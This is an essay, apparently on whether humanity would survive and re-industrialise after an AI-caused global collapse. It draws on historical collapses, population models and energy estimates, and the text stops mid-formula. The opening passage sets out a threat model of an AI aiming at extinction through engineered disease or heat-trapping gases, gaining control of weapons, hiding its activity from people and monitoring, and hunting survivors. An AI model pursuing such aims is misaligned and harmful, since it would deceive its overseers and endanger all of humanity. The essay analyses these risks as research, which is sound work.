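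The team considered engineered diseases more dangerous. A disease spreads by itself, so the number of weapons doesn't limit the number of deaths. Vermeer writes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens to kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach them all. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord similarly put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

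An economic collapse could make such weapons harder to control. After the Soviet Union fell, the United States, Japan and European countries paid thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly for fear that the scientists would sell their skills. If every country's economy failed at once, no outside government could afford to do this. But a government has little use for a disease that would kill its own people. The greater danger would come from a small group that wanted everyone dead, or from a weapon that spread further than its makers intended.

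The third route was climate change. Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise production of the gases and hide it from international monitoring.

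Vermeer lists four things an AI would need for any of these plans. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after society collapsed so that it could kill the survivors. He concludes that none of the routes could lead to extinction by accident, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

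Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI in permanent control could order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in past genocides, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks survivors would be safe just because they were scattered. But the argument assumes that AI has already taken permanent control, which an economic collapse or a war between states would not bring about by itself.

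### Whether war would kill the last survivors

A nuclear war could turn a collapse that killed hundreds of millions into one that killed billions, but it would probably not kill everyone. By the superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament, only about one economic collapse in 50 would end in extinction, even if every collapse led to a nuclear catastrophe.

Wars between human governments also tend to be self-limiting. Armies need food, fuel and people willing to obey, and each side wants some of its own people to live. Once a war has destroyed the states fighting it, nobody is left to send missiles or troops to a remote island.

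An engineered disease could keep spreading after governments had collapsed, and self-repairing machines could keep hunting survivors or poisoning the air. Either could be the common cause that Rodriguez's argument allows for. Disease is the more plausible way for a war that followed an economic collapse to cause extinction, because it would need no support after its release, while the machines would have to keep working without the human economy.

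## What past collapses show

No earlier society ran on electricity, software or worldwide supply chains, so none of the collapses below is a close model of one caused by AI. But archaeologists and historians have studied many places where trade, government and skilled crafts failed together, and they can often say roughly how many people remained and which skills disappeared.

The figures in the table are rough, and scholars dispute most of them. Archaeologists usually estimate ancient populations by counting houses or settlements, which can't distinguish people who died from people who moved away.

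| Case | Loss of population | What disappeared | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece after 1200 BC | Perhaps half or more | Palaces, writing | Writing returned after about 400 years |
| Britain after about AD 400 | Perhaps half | Coinage, the potter's wheel | About 200 years for coins, 300 for the wheel |
| Southern Maya cities, about 750–950 | Up to 90% | Royal courts, dated monuments | Many cities never refilled |
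| England after 1348 | About 45% in three years | Very little | Nearly 300 years for population |
| The Americas after 1492 | About 90% in a century | Whole states and many languages | About 350 years for population, with mass immigration |
| Norse Greenland, by about 1450 | All of 2,000 or so | The whole settlement | None |
| Easter Island before 1722 | No crash visible in DNA | Most of the forest | No crash to recover from |

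### Greece after 1200 BC

Within a few decades of 1200 BC, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, attackers burned the Syrian port of Ugarit, and fire destroyed the palaces of Mycenaean Greece. Earlier historians blamed seaborne raiders known as the Sea Peoples. The archaeologist Eric Cline argued in *1177 B.C.* (2014) that no single cause was enough. In his account, drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and rebellion came close together, and the kingdoms depended on one another's trade, so each kingdom's failure hurt the others. Sturt Manning and colleagues reported in 2023 that tree rings from central Turkey point to three exceptionally dry years in a row around 1198–1196 BC, around the time the Hittites abandoned their capital.

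The Late Bronze Age collapse, around 1200 BC, is probably the closest ancient parallel to the cascade that Kasirzadeh describes, and its effects were very uneven. Egypt lost territory but survived. Phoenician ports in what is now Lebanon later traded more widely than before. In Greece, the archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass counted about 320 occupied sites from the thirteenth century BC, 130 from the twelfth and 40 from the eleventh. The population probably fell less sharply than the number of known sites, because the later villages are harder to find and date.

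The Greeks also stopped writing. Palace scribes had used a script called Linear B, mostly to keep lists of sheep, oil, bronze and workers. Once the palaces had burned, nobody needed the lists, and the few people who knew the script had no reason to teach it. Farmers still knew how to grow barley and olives, and smiths learned to work iron during the same centuries. When the Greeks began to write again in the eighth century BC, they adapted the alphabet that the Phoenicians had kept using. The new script was easier to learn than Linear B.

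### The end of Roman Britain

The western Roman Empire lost territory throughout the fifth century, and in 476 a general deposed the last emperor in Italy. Most accounts of its fall include civil wars, invasions, and the Vandals' conquest of North Africa, which deprived the government of taxes and the city of Rome of grain. Rome had perhaps half a million people in 400 and a tenth as many by about 550. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453.

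The technological loss was especially severe in Britain. The Roman state had brought in coins to pay soldiers and officials, whose spending supported potters, builders and traders. New coins stopped arriving soon after 400, and the large potteries closed within a few decades. People made pots by hand or went without, and built in wood instead of brick and mortared stone. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that the economy sank below its pre-Roman level. Under Roman rule, people had come to rely on distant specialists, and by the time those specialists stopped producing, the simpler local skills of pre-Roman Britain had been lost.

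The Britons who lost their potters could still grow food, and so could most people elsewhere in the former empire, so that argument should be more worrying for people who rely on supermarkets. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten estimated heights from European skeletons and found in 2005 that people were taller in the fifth and sixth centuries than under the empire. Taller people have usually eaten better or been ill less often in childhood. Fewer people were competing for the same land by then, so the survivors may have lived better partly because others had died.

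### Maya cities and drought

Between about 750 and 950, Maya rulers in the southern lowlands, mainly in today's Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, stopped putting up monuments, and people left one city after another. In 2018, Nicholas Evans and colleagues used water trapped in gypsum from a lake bed in Yucatán to estimate that annual rainfall had fallen by 41% to 54% during the droughts of this period. Wars between cities had become more destructive, farmers had cleared much of the forest, and kings who claimed to bring rain lost authority when it failed.

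Drought can't be the whole explanation, because Chichén Itzá grew into a great city in the drier north at around the same time. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, warn against concluding that a change in climate caused a social change just because their dates seem to match. They studied a remote upland site in the north of Ireland where people stayed through the climate swings of the last thousand years.

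Many Maya moved north or to the coast, and scribes went on making books until after the Spanish conquest. More than 6 million people speak Mayan languages today. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, a study of farming communities in the American Southwest, says that what looks like a collapse in the archaeological record may often be a change in how people lived, with no great loss of life. The southern Maya lowlands did lose people, but nobody knows how many died there and how many left.

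### The Black Death and the conquest of the Americas

Plague reached England in 1348. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that the population fell from about 4.8 million to 2.6 million by 1351. Parliament still met, and in 1351 it passed a law to hold down wages, because surviving labourers were demanding more. Judges enforced the law, officials kept collecting taxes, and the king continued his war with France.

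The plague in England is the closest historical case to Rodriguez's first scenario, in which half the population dies and the infrastructure stays intact. It supports her doubt that civilisation would collapse. But England had a great advantage over a modern country, because most survivors already worked on the land, and their food came from nearby fields and depended on animals, ploughs and seed that the plague did not affect.

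The peoples of the Americas suffered many shocks in succession as European colonists brought smallpox, measles and influenza, made war, enslaved people and seized land. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that around 90% had died by 1600. Repeated losses compound, so if six epidemics each killed 30% of a hypothetical population that could not grow between them, only about 12% (0.7^6) would remain.

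When Europeans colonised the Americas, some peoples disappeared as distinct societies, but survivors remained across both continents. This case is more relevant to the machine economy described earlier than the fall of Rome is, because a stronger society was growing on the land where people were dying. But the colonists wanted labour and tribute, which self-maintaining machines would not need.

### Small populations on remote islands

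Norse farmers settled in Greenland around 985. As the climate cooled, they relied increasingly on seals, which protected them when crops and livestock did badly but left them dependent on few foods. Fewer ships came from Norway as the trade in walrus ivory declined. The last written record from the settlement describes a wedding in 1408, and by about 1450 the farms were probably empty. Some settlers may have sailed to Iceland. Inuit hunters, whose boats and harpoons suited the conditions better, went on living in Greenland.

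Polynesians lived on the Pacific islands of Pitcairn and Henderson for several centuries, but both islands were uninhabited when Europeans arrived. The archaeologist Marshall Weisler found that the islanders imported stone and shell from Mangareva, hundreds of kilometres away, until around 1500. They may have died out because they lost a trading partner they could not live without, though the last of them could also have left.

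These cases are directly relevant to Rodriguez's calculation because they show that small isolated groups sometimes fail completely. These groups also took a long time to fail. The Norse colony lasted more than 400 years, whereas her estimates cover only about one generation.

A 2024 DNA study found no sign that Easter Island's population crashed in the 1600s, as Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) claims. Diamond describes islanders who felled their forest, ran short of food and fought one another until most had died, before Europeans arrived in 1722. The island was for years the most famous example of a society that destroyed itself. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied the DNA of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. When a population shrinks to a small number, its descendants share more long, identical stretches of DNA because they have the same few ancestors. The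 researchers found signs of a small founding population followed by steady growth.

Fifteen genomes can't rule out hunger or a brief decline, but a loss of most of the population should have left a trace in them. The island's population collapsed in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the inhabitants and smallpox followed. By 1877 only about 110 people remained, close to the bottom of Rodriguez's range for a minimum viable population. Several thousand people now identify as Rapanui, though many also have ancestors from elsewhere.

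### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Famous collapses are a biased sample, because people seldom write books about places where little happened. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared falls in population across 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years.

One study used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of human activity. A region with many dated remains from one century and few from the next probably lost people in between. The study fitted a curve of steady growth to each region's index and found 154 downturns, where the index fell significantly below the curve.

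They then measured how far each population fell and how well it recovered. Let *b* be the level of activity at the start of a downturn, *x* the lowest level, and *e* the level at the end:

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

If activity falls from 100 to 60 and has recovered to 90 when the downturn ends, resistance is 1 − 80/140, or 0.43, and resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6. Resistance would be 1 if the population lost nothing, and resilience would be 1 if it regained everything it had lost.

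The median resilience was 0.64, so by the end of a typical downturn the gap had shrunk to about 22% of its greatest size. Activity fell by more than half in only about a third of cases. But recovery was slow: the median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500. In 86% of cases activity was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, often because another downturn soon interrupted the recovery.

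Populations that had more frequent downturns shrank less during them and recovered better. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than people who lived by fishing or by a mixture of methods. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors learned from each crisis and passed on the lessons, such as how to use the land or whom to ask for help. If this explanation is right, the modern world may be poorly prepared for a global collapse because nobody has experienced one.

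This result calls for caution. Frequency is measured by dividing a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length, so short downturns automatically count as frequent. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, some of the link between frequency and resistance comes from this calculation. The cause of 65 of the 154 downturns is unclear. Riris and colleagues also left out events of ten years or less and regions with no reported downturns, so their data provide little evidence about sudden crashes from which people quickly recovered.

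### Do states grow old?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, asked whether the risk that a state will end depends on its age. Their sample consisted of 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply to patients and engineers to machines. It calculates the proportion of states of a given age that end in the next period:

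risk at a given age = states that end in the period / states still existing when it begins

In an invented sample of 100 states, 10 end in their first fifty years, a risk of 10%. Of the remaining 90, 27 end in the next fifty years, a risk of 30%, so these states have become more fragile with age. If age made no difference, only 9 of the 90 would have ended in that period.

Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of collapse rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that exploit people could weaken a state until it can no longer survive a drought or an invasion. The pattern fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

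The end of a state is a much smaller event than a collapse. A new dynasty or a foreign conqueror may replace a government while farmers keep sowing the same fields. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer model of the premodern Old World, 30% of states collapse from within and expanding neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires in the model all collapse from within, because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them. A world economy is similar in that it has no neighbour to conquer it. But the model concerns farming empires in which too many people compete for elite positions, so it is weak evidence about an industrial world.

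### Kemp's case that the next collapse would be worse

*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) is the broadest recent attempt to explain why societies collapse. It combines archaeology and psychology with a database of states. Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, puts the database at 300 states, while the book's publisher advertises more than 440 "societal lifespans". Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, reports the same pattern of ageing as Scheffer's study, but he co-authored that study, so his finding is hardly independent confirmation.

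Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" and calls these societies Goliaths. A Goliath is a collection of hierarchies that some people maintain by violence, such as master over slave or ruler over subject. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he named three conditions that help a Goliath form: resources are easy to see, steal and store, a small group can monopolise the best weapons, and ordinary people find it hard to leave. Grain meets the first condition because it ripens all at once and keeps for years. Farmers in Papua New Guinea grew bananas, yams and taro, which soon rot, and never formed a state.

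In Kemp's account, wealth and power become more concentrated over time and make a society fragile, until it collapses under a shock it might once have survived. He argues that ordinary people have often been better off afterwards, because they no longer had to pay tribute or fight their rulers' wars. Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare* explains that most surviving laments come from elites who had lost their privileges. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019) quotes an Egyptian inscription claiming that people in Upper Egypt were so hungry that they ate their children. It comes from the tomb of a provincial governor, Ankhtifi, who went on to boast that nobody in his own district had starved.

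Kemp is right that such sources are unreliable, but his conclusion may be too optimistic. Skeletons and house sizes can show that survivors lived well, but a population can look healthier simply because the poorest have died and left more land for everyone else. *Goliath's Curse*, Peace Magazine's review of his book, mentions the accusation that he exaggerates both the dark side of governments and the benefits of collapse. In another review with the same title, Otchere (2026) finds Kemp's view of how states arose debatable.

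Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to liberate people. In a taz interview, *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*, he said that earlier societies had no weapons that could kill half of humanity, whereas a single mistake with nuclear weapons could now do so. He added that no place is completely safe from nuclear weapons, climate change, biological dangers, or a cyberattack or solar storm that destroys industrial infrastructure. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that people could once go back to farming or foraging when a state failed, but most are now specialists who depend on global infrastructure. Because modern systems are so fast and tightly connected, Kemp expects the next collapse to be global, swift and probably irreversible.

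The *Peace Magazine* reviewer considers the part of the book about the future its weakest, since past collapses may be no guide to what comes next, and adds that Kemp contradicts his own claim that the modern world is only an intensification of the past. The first criticism applies equally to reassuring uses of history. If the past is a poor guide, the survival of the Maya doesn't prove that anyone would survive the failure of every power grid. Kemp declined to give the newspaper taz a probability of global collapse, because even the best forecasters do badly over long periods.

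### How much reassurance the past offers

In every large case above, some people lost their governments, their money and even their writing but kept farming, fishing or herding, or moved somewhere they could. This supports Rodriguez's claim that humanity has been hard to destroy because it consists of many different groups in different places.

The strongest objection is that most people in past societies could feed themselves. Perhaps four fifths of the Roman Empire's population lived by farming, compared with about a quarter of the world's workers today and about 1% of Britain's. The same breakdown would therefore kill a much larger share of people now. But there are also far more people. Rodriguez's figure of 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers exceeds the whole world population in Roman times, which was perhaps 200 to 300 million. If 95% of people died today, about 400 million would be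 left, slightly more than the world population in 1400.

People in the past could also move to places that had not collapsed. The Maya went north, and Romans in Italy could flee to the eastern empire. In a global collapse there would be no such place to go, and owners or soldiers might keep people off the best land. Mass death would eventually leave land empty, but many people would starve before they could use it.

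Those places took in refugees and also helped people regain lost skills. The Greeks borrowed an alphabet from the Phoenicians, and the English relearned how to mint coins from their neighbours in Gaul. If every industrial country failed at once, survivors would have to rely on books, abandoned machines and whoever remembered how to use them. This part of the objection is more about how much technology people would lose, and for how long, than about whether they would live.

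The speed of a collapse also matters. Riris and colleagues point out that the depopulation of the Americas took centuries and that the countryside of the western Roman Empire was losing people long before imperial power failed. A family that has decades can move, plant new crops and teach its children other skills, but a city whose automated deliveries fail may have only days to adapt.

Nor did any premodern collapse test whether scattered farmers could survive nuclear weapons or self-repairing machines.

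### Why nobody can find their own extinction in the past

History could look reassuring even if humanity had only been lucky, because people can study the past only if their ancestors survived it. This bias, called an observation selection effect, arises when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

If 1,000 planets each had a species like ours with a 1% chance of dying out every century, about 7 of the species would still exist after 500 centuries (1,000 × 0.99^500). Historians on those 7 planets would find an unbroken record of survival. They might conclude that their species is very hard to kill, although it faced the same danger as the other 993.

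Philosophers disagree about how strongly humanity's past survival suggests that the risk of extinction was low. On one view, it is no evidence at all, because any observer would see a record of survival whatever the risk had been. John Leslie answered with the story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, a long history of survival would be less surprising if the danger had been low.

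Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this kind of reasoning in 2019 to estimate the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 87,000 each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 10%, so they thought the true risk was probably lower. They also looked at how long other mammal species had lasted. That evidence largely avoids the bias, because people are still here to notice when another species dies out.

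The selection effect only slightly weakens the evidence from regional collapses, because people elsewhere survived to study them. Archaeologists were able to discover that the Norse disappeared from Greenland, and historians in other countries could also have found out if every Maya had died. The evidence that most regional collapses left survivors is therefore sound, although some failed communities left few traces.

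The effect does undermine the argument that humanity has survived every collapse so far and would therefore survive a global one. None of the earlier collapses put the whole species at risk. While the southern Maya cities were emptying, Baghdad was one of the largest cities in the world, and neither population knew the other existed.

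## Whether industrial technology would return

The survivors of a worldwide collapse might live for thousands of years without rebuilding industry. People can farm without steel or electricity, and no neighbouring society would be left to teach the survivors lost skills.

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that writers on the subject rarely define recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki think a recovered civilisation need not have today's technologies or institutions. A reasonable test is whether people can again make steel, fertiliser and electricity in large quantities, with or without computers.

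### Which capacities would go first

A collapsing society would probably lose the technologies with the longest supply chains first, though nobody has tested this. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, buys from about 5,000 suppliers. A blacksmith needs iron, charcoal, a hammer and an anvil. Suppose each supplier has a 99% chance of still working after a disaster, and a manufacturer needs all of its suppliers. A manufacturer with 5 suppliers would have a 95% chance of carrying on (0.99^5), and one with 500 would have a chance below 1%. Real firms can sometimes find substitutes, but a firm with more suppliers would have to find more of them.

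Recovery would also depend on rare specialists. If one person in 100,000 knows how to run a certain chemical process, 80 million survivors would include about 800 who do, but an isolated town of 10,000 would probably have none. AI could make such specialists even rarer by replacing them years before the collapse.

Machines would keep running after the factories that made them closed, until spare parts ran out. If 5% of the world's working water pumps failed for good each year, about half would still work after 14 years, but fewer than 1 in 100 after a century.

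| Capacity | What it needs | What survivors could use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Thousands of suppliers, extremely pure materials | Existing computers, perhaps for decades |
| Making most modern medicines | Chemical plants, sterile equipment, often refrigeration | Stocks, for months or years |
| Running power grids and engines | Fuel, trained crews, transformers, bearings | Parts from abandoned machines, for decades |
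| Working metal | A furnace, charcoal, a skilled smith | Scrap, for centuries |
| Farming | Seed, soil, simple tools, experience | Stored food, for months or years |

A product can be cheap or look simple and still be hard to make. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, Lewis Dartnell gave the example of solar panels, which look simple and need little maintenance but contain silicon almost as pure as a computer chip's. He doubted that survivors could skip coal and steam and go straight to solar panels, because a society would already need plenty of energy to make them.

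### Tasmania and the loss of skills

Small groups can also forget things their ancestors knew. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and its population of about 4,000 had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. By then, Tasmanians used about two dozen kinds of tool, while mainland Australians used hundreds. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but gave up both several thousand years ago.

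Henrich's explanation is that most learners end up slightly worse than the person they copy. A few do better, and a large population has more of these lucky or gifted learners for the next generation to imitate. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and the average level of skill changes in each generation by:

change in skill = *b* × (ln *N* + 0.58) − *a*

*N* is the number of learners, *a* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *b* is how much the learners vary. Skill holds steady when the two terms are equal. That takes about 600 people if *a* is 7 times *b*, about 4,500 if it is 9 times *b*, and about 34,000 if it is 11 times *b*. A somewhat harder skill can therefore need a far larger group to maintain it.

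Critics doubt that a small population explains why Tasmanians lost technology. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment and how often they move than on population size. Tasmanians may have stopped making bone tools because they needed less sewn clothing as the climate warmed, and stopped fishing because seals and shellfish were better food. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population to complex tools is weak, and that people often learn from their parents rather than from the best craftsman. However, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

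Even if Henrich is right about the Tasmanians, they still lived in isolation with their simpler tools for about 10,000 years, until British colonists killed or displaced most of them. His model would be a serious worry for scattered bands of a few hundred survivors, but much less so for 80 million people who could trade, travel and read.

### What survivors would have to work with

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that civilisation would probably return. Isolated peoples have founded civilisations at least seven times, he writes, and the next attempt should be easier. Survivors would have domesticated animals and crops, which took early farmers thousands of years to breed. They could reforge iron from old railings without smelting ore. They would also know that industry was possible, because its remains would be all around them.

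Rodriguez reached a similar view in a second study. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Much of the study summarises Dartnell's book. With simple tools, manure and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people, who could then do something else. Soap, latrines and a drink of water, sugar and salt for people with diarrhoea would prevent many of the deaths that were common before modern medicine.

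Metal would be plentiful. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that even a skyscraper's rusted frame would be a rich ore after 1,000 years. Rodriguez cites a machinist who built a complete metal workshop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged parts could also save a lot of time. She says the first accurate metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but anyone who finds one can use it to cut more.

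Books are the main reason to expect survivors to do better than the Tasmanians. According to Rodriguez, the world has 2.6 million libraries, and about 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. She acknowledges that people have sometimes lost a technology while examples of it survived. Europeans largely stopped building in concrete after the Roman period, although the Pantheon was still standing.

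Reading about a process may not be enough to repeat it. Dartnell thinks existing libraries are badly organised for beginners, because their books explain how factories do things now and leave out the simpler stages in between. In the 2000s, even the American government found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Engineers took years to make it again, even with a working economy to support them.

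The optimists' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be, because they did not work independently. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's study, which draws heavily on conversations with him and with Haydn Belfield, who researched existential risk at Cambridge. MacAskill advised Rodriguez on the project, and both she and Dartnell contributed to his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

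### Coal, charcoal and water power

Britain industrialised by burning coal that miners could reach with hand tools, and much of that coal is gone. In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell asked whether an industrial society could arise without fossil fuels. His answer, quoted in Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." The first steam engines turned only about 1% of their fuel's energy into useful work. In a passage reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he wonders whether anyone would have had the chance to try such wasteful machines without easily mined coal.

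Dartnell has since explained that the essay was about a collapse one or two centuries from now, or survivors who live far from a coalfield. He expects oil to be hard to get, because most of what remains is difficult to reach. But he thinks plenty of coal lies close to the surface in places such as China and Russia.

The figures support him for now. *Peak coal* gives two estimates from 2015 of the world's remaining reserves, 891 billion and 968 billion tonnes. The world has mined roughly 90 billion tonnes since then. Much of what remains is deep underground, but the US Energy Information Administration's estimates imply that the US could still mine about 95 billion tonnes from the surface. Rodriguez notes that one surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, which by her figures was twice Britain's output in 1850. A society that burned 50 million tonnes a year could run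 on America's surface coal for 1,900 years, but at the present world rate of about 9 billion tonnes a year, it would last less than 11 years.

So a shortage of fuel would probably not prevent recovery from a collapse this century, though it could prevent recovery from a later one if people keep mining. Location could also be a problem, since survivors in New Zealand or Argentina would have no easy way to fetch coal from Wyoming. Wyoming's coal also lies under thick rock and is poorly suited to making coke, the fuel that most blast furnaces use.

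Charcoal can replace coke, and Dartnell points out that Brazil already makes some of its steel with it. The land required is:

hectares of woodland = tonnes of iron per year × tonnes of wood per tonne of iron / tonnes of wood per hectare per year

If smelting a tonne of iron with charcoal takes 10 tonnes of dry wood, and a hectare grows 5 tonnes a year, then each tonne of iron made per year needs 2 hectares of forest. Britain made about 2.5 million tonnes of iron in 1850, which would have taken 5 million hectares, or more than a fifth of the island. That shows why the British turned to coal, but 5 million hectares is only about 0.1% of the world's forests. Making today's 1.9 billion tonnes of steel this way would take nearly all of them. Charcoal could therefore restart industry but not support it at its present size. Dartnell expects forests to spread over abandoned farmland within a decade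 or two of a mass die-off, and wood to become scarce again as the population grows.

Hydroelectric dams could supply much of the electricity. They now generate a little over 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year worldwide, which would give 80 million people 50,000 each. Rodriguez puts the average European's use of all kinds of energy at 40,000 kilowatt-hours. Survivors would do very well if they could keep even a tenth of the dams working, but progress would be much slower if the turbines failed before anyone could repair them. Rodriguez mentions an old-fashioned windmill that produced just over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year when researchers fitted it with a generator. A village would need about one such windmill per person to use as much energy as Europeans do now.

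As Dartnell argues in an extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, even with electricity, people have few good ways to reach the temperatures that heavy industry needs without burning something. But electricity can reduce the amount they burn. Swedish engineers were smelting iron with hydroelectric power and charcoal by about 1910.

### Damage to climate and soil

Rodriguez now considers technological stagnation somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the study, mainly because of climate change. She writes that extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would then take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's level.

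Global warming would prevent industrial recovery only if it ruined farming nearly everywhere. People now grow crops in climates as different as Finland's and Sudan's, and a collapse would end most industrial emissions. But the climate of a warmer world could still be unreliable, which might keep harvests too small to feed anyone but the farmers.

Worn-out soil would be a smaller problem for 80 million survivors than for 8 billion people, because the survivors could choose the best land left. Daniel Evans and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 16% of the conventionally farmed soils they studied would lose their top 30 centimetres within a century, which would be a grave problem for a population of today's size.

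### One industrial revolution

Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects people to take it up again quickly if they lose it. Industry arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and the philosopher Karim Jebari has argued from this contrast that it may be much less likely to return. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a discussion of his talk, tentatively suggests that industry arose only once because steam engines and factories spread too fast for other societies to invent them separately.

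Historians disagree about how much Britain's industrialisation depended on luck. Some think a growing population with money to spend was enough, and that Rome or Song-dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, could have industrialised centuries earlier. Others think Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention.

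Rodriguez tried to allow for both views. She assumed a farming society has the same chance of industrialising every year, with an average wait of 10,000 years. Under that assumption, industry would appear between 500 and 30,000 years after farming began in 90% of cases. If Britain had industrialised against odds of 10 to 1, the average wait would be about 90,000 years.

She then estimated how much faster or slower a second attempt would be.

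| Influence | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

This gives a recovery time of about 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on the more pessimistic assumption about Britain's luck. The result depends mostly on one row, the speed-up from institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the total is about 0.5 to 9. A 10,000-year wait would then become 1,100 to 18,000 years, so the second industrial revolution could take longer to arrive than the first.

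A commenter on Rodriguez's study thought she was far too cautious, and expected survivors of most collapses to recover technology from well into the twentieth century within 10 years. That is plausible if engineers survive and some power stations still work. But Rodriguez was considering a much more severe collapse, in which everyone who remembered the old world had died and people had gone back to hunting and gathering.

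### How a long regression becomes extinction

A society without modern technology can't deflect an asteroid or develop a vaccine. If it faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, *μ*, its chance of dying out within *t* years is:

P = 1 − e^(−*μt*)

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives two limits on the natural risk besides the 1 in 87,000 a year mentioned earlier. The table uses the formula to apply all three to future periods.

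| Time without recovery | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.1% | 7% |
| 10,000 years | 1.1% | 11% | 51% |
| 100,000 years | 11% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 1 million years | 68% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

All three rates are upper bounds, so the 51% is not a forecast. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting the 200,000 years they have existed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the true rate is almost certainly lower. The lowest figure is based on the genus *Homo*'s 2 million years of survival. That bound may be too low for a single species, since the Neanderthals and several other human species died out in that time.

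They also checked whether the selection effect described in the last section could have biased their results. When they assumed that scientific observers appear by chance, at a constant rate, the limits rose by less than a factor of two. Their method fails if a species always needs almost 200,000 years to produce observers, but they consider that implausible.

The limits cover only dangers that early humans also faced. Survivors of a modern collapse might also face a damaged climate, stored pathogens or machines that still worked. But tens of millions of farmers would be harder to wipe out than the much smaller populations of the Stone Age. The earlier example of a 1% risk per century is higher than even the 1 in 14,000 limit, so it would make sense only if some of these newer dangers remained.

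If industrial technology never returned, any constant risk of extinction above zero would eventually lead to extinction. Even without asteroids or disease, the Sun's growing heat will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so. Everything Rodriguez says about the first generation of survivors is compatible with that outcome.

### Published odds of recovery

Rodriguez's second study puts the chance of recovering before a natural extinction at between 97% and 99.99%. Her results fit a formula for a race between two chance events:

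chance that recovery comes first = *E* / (*E* + *R*)

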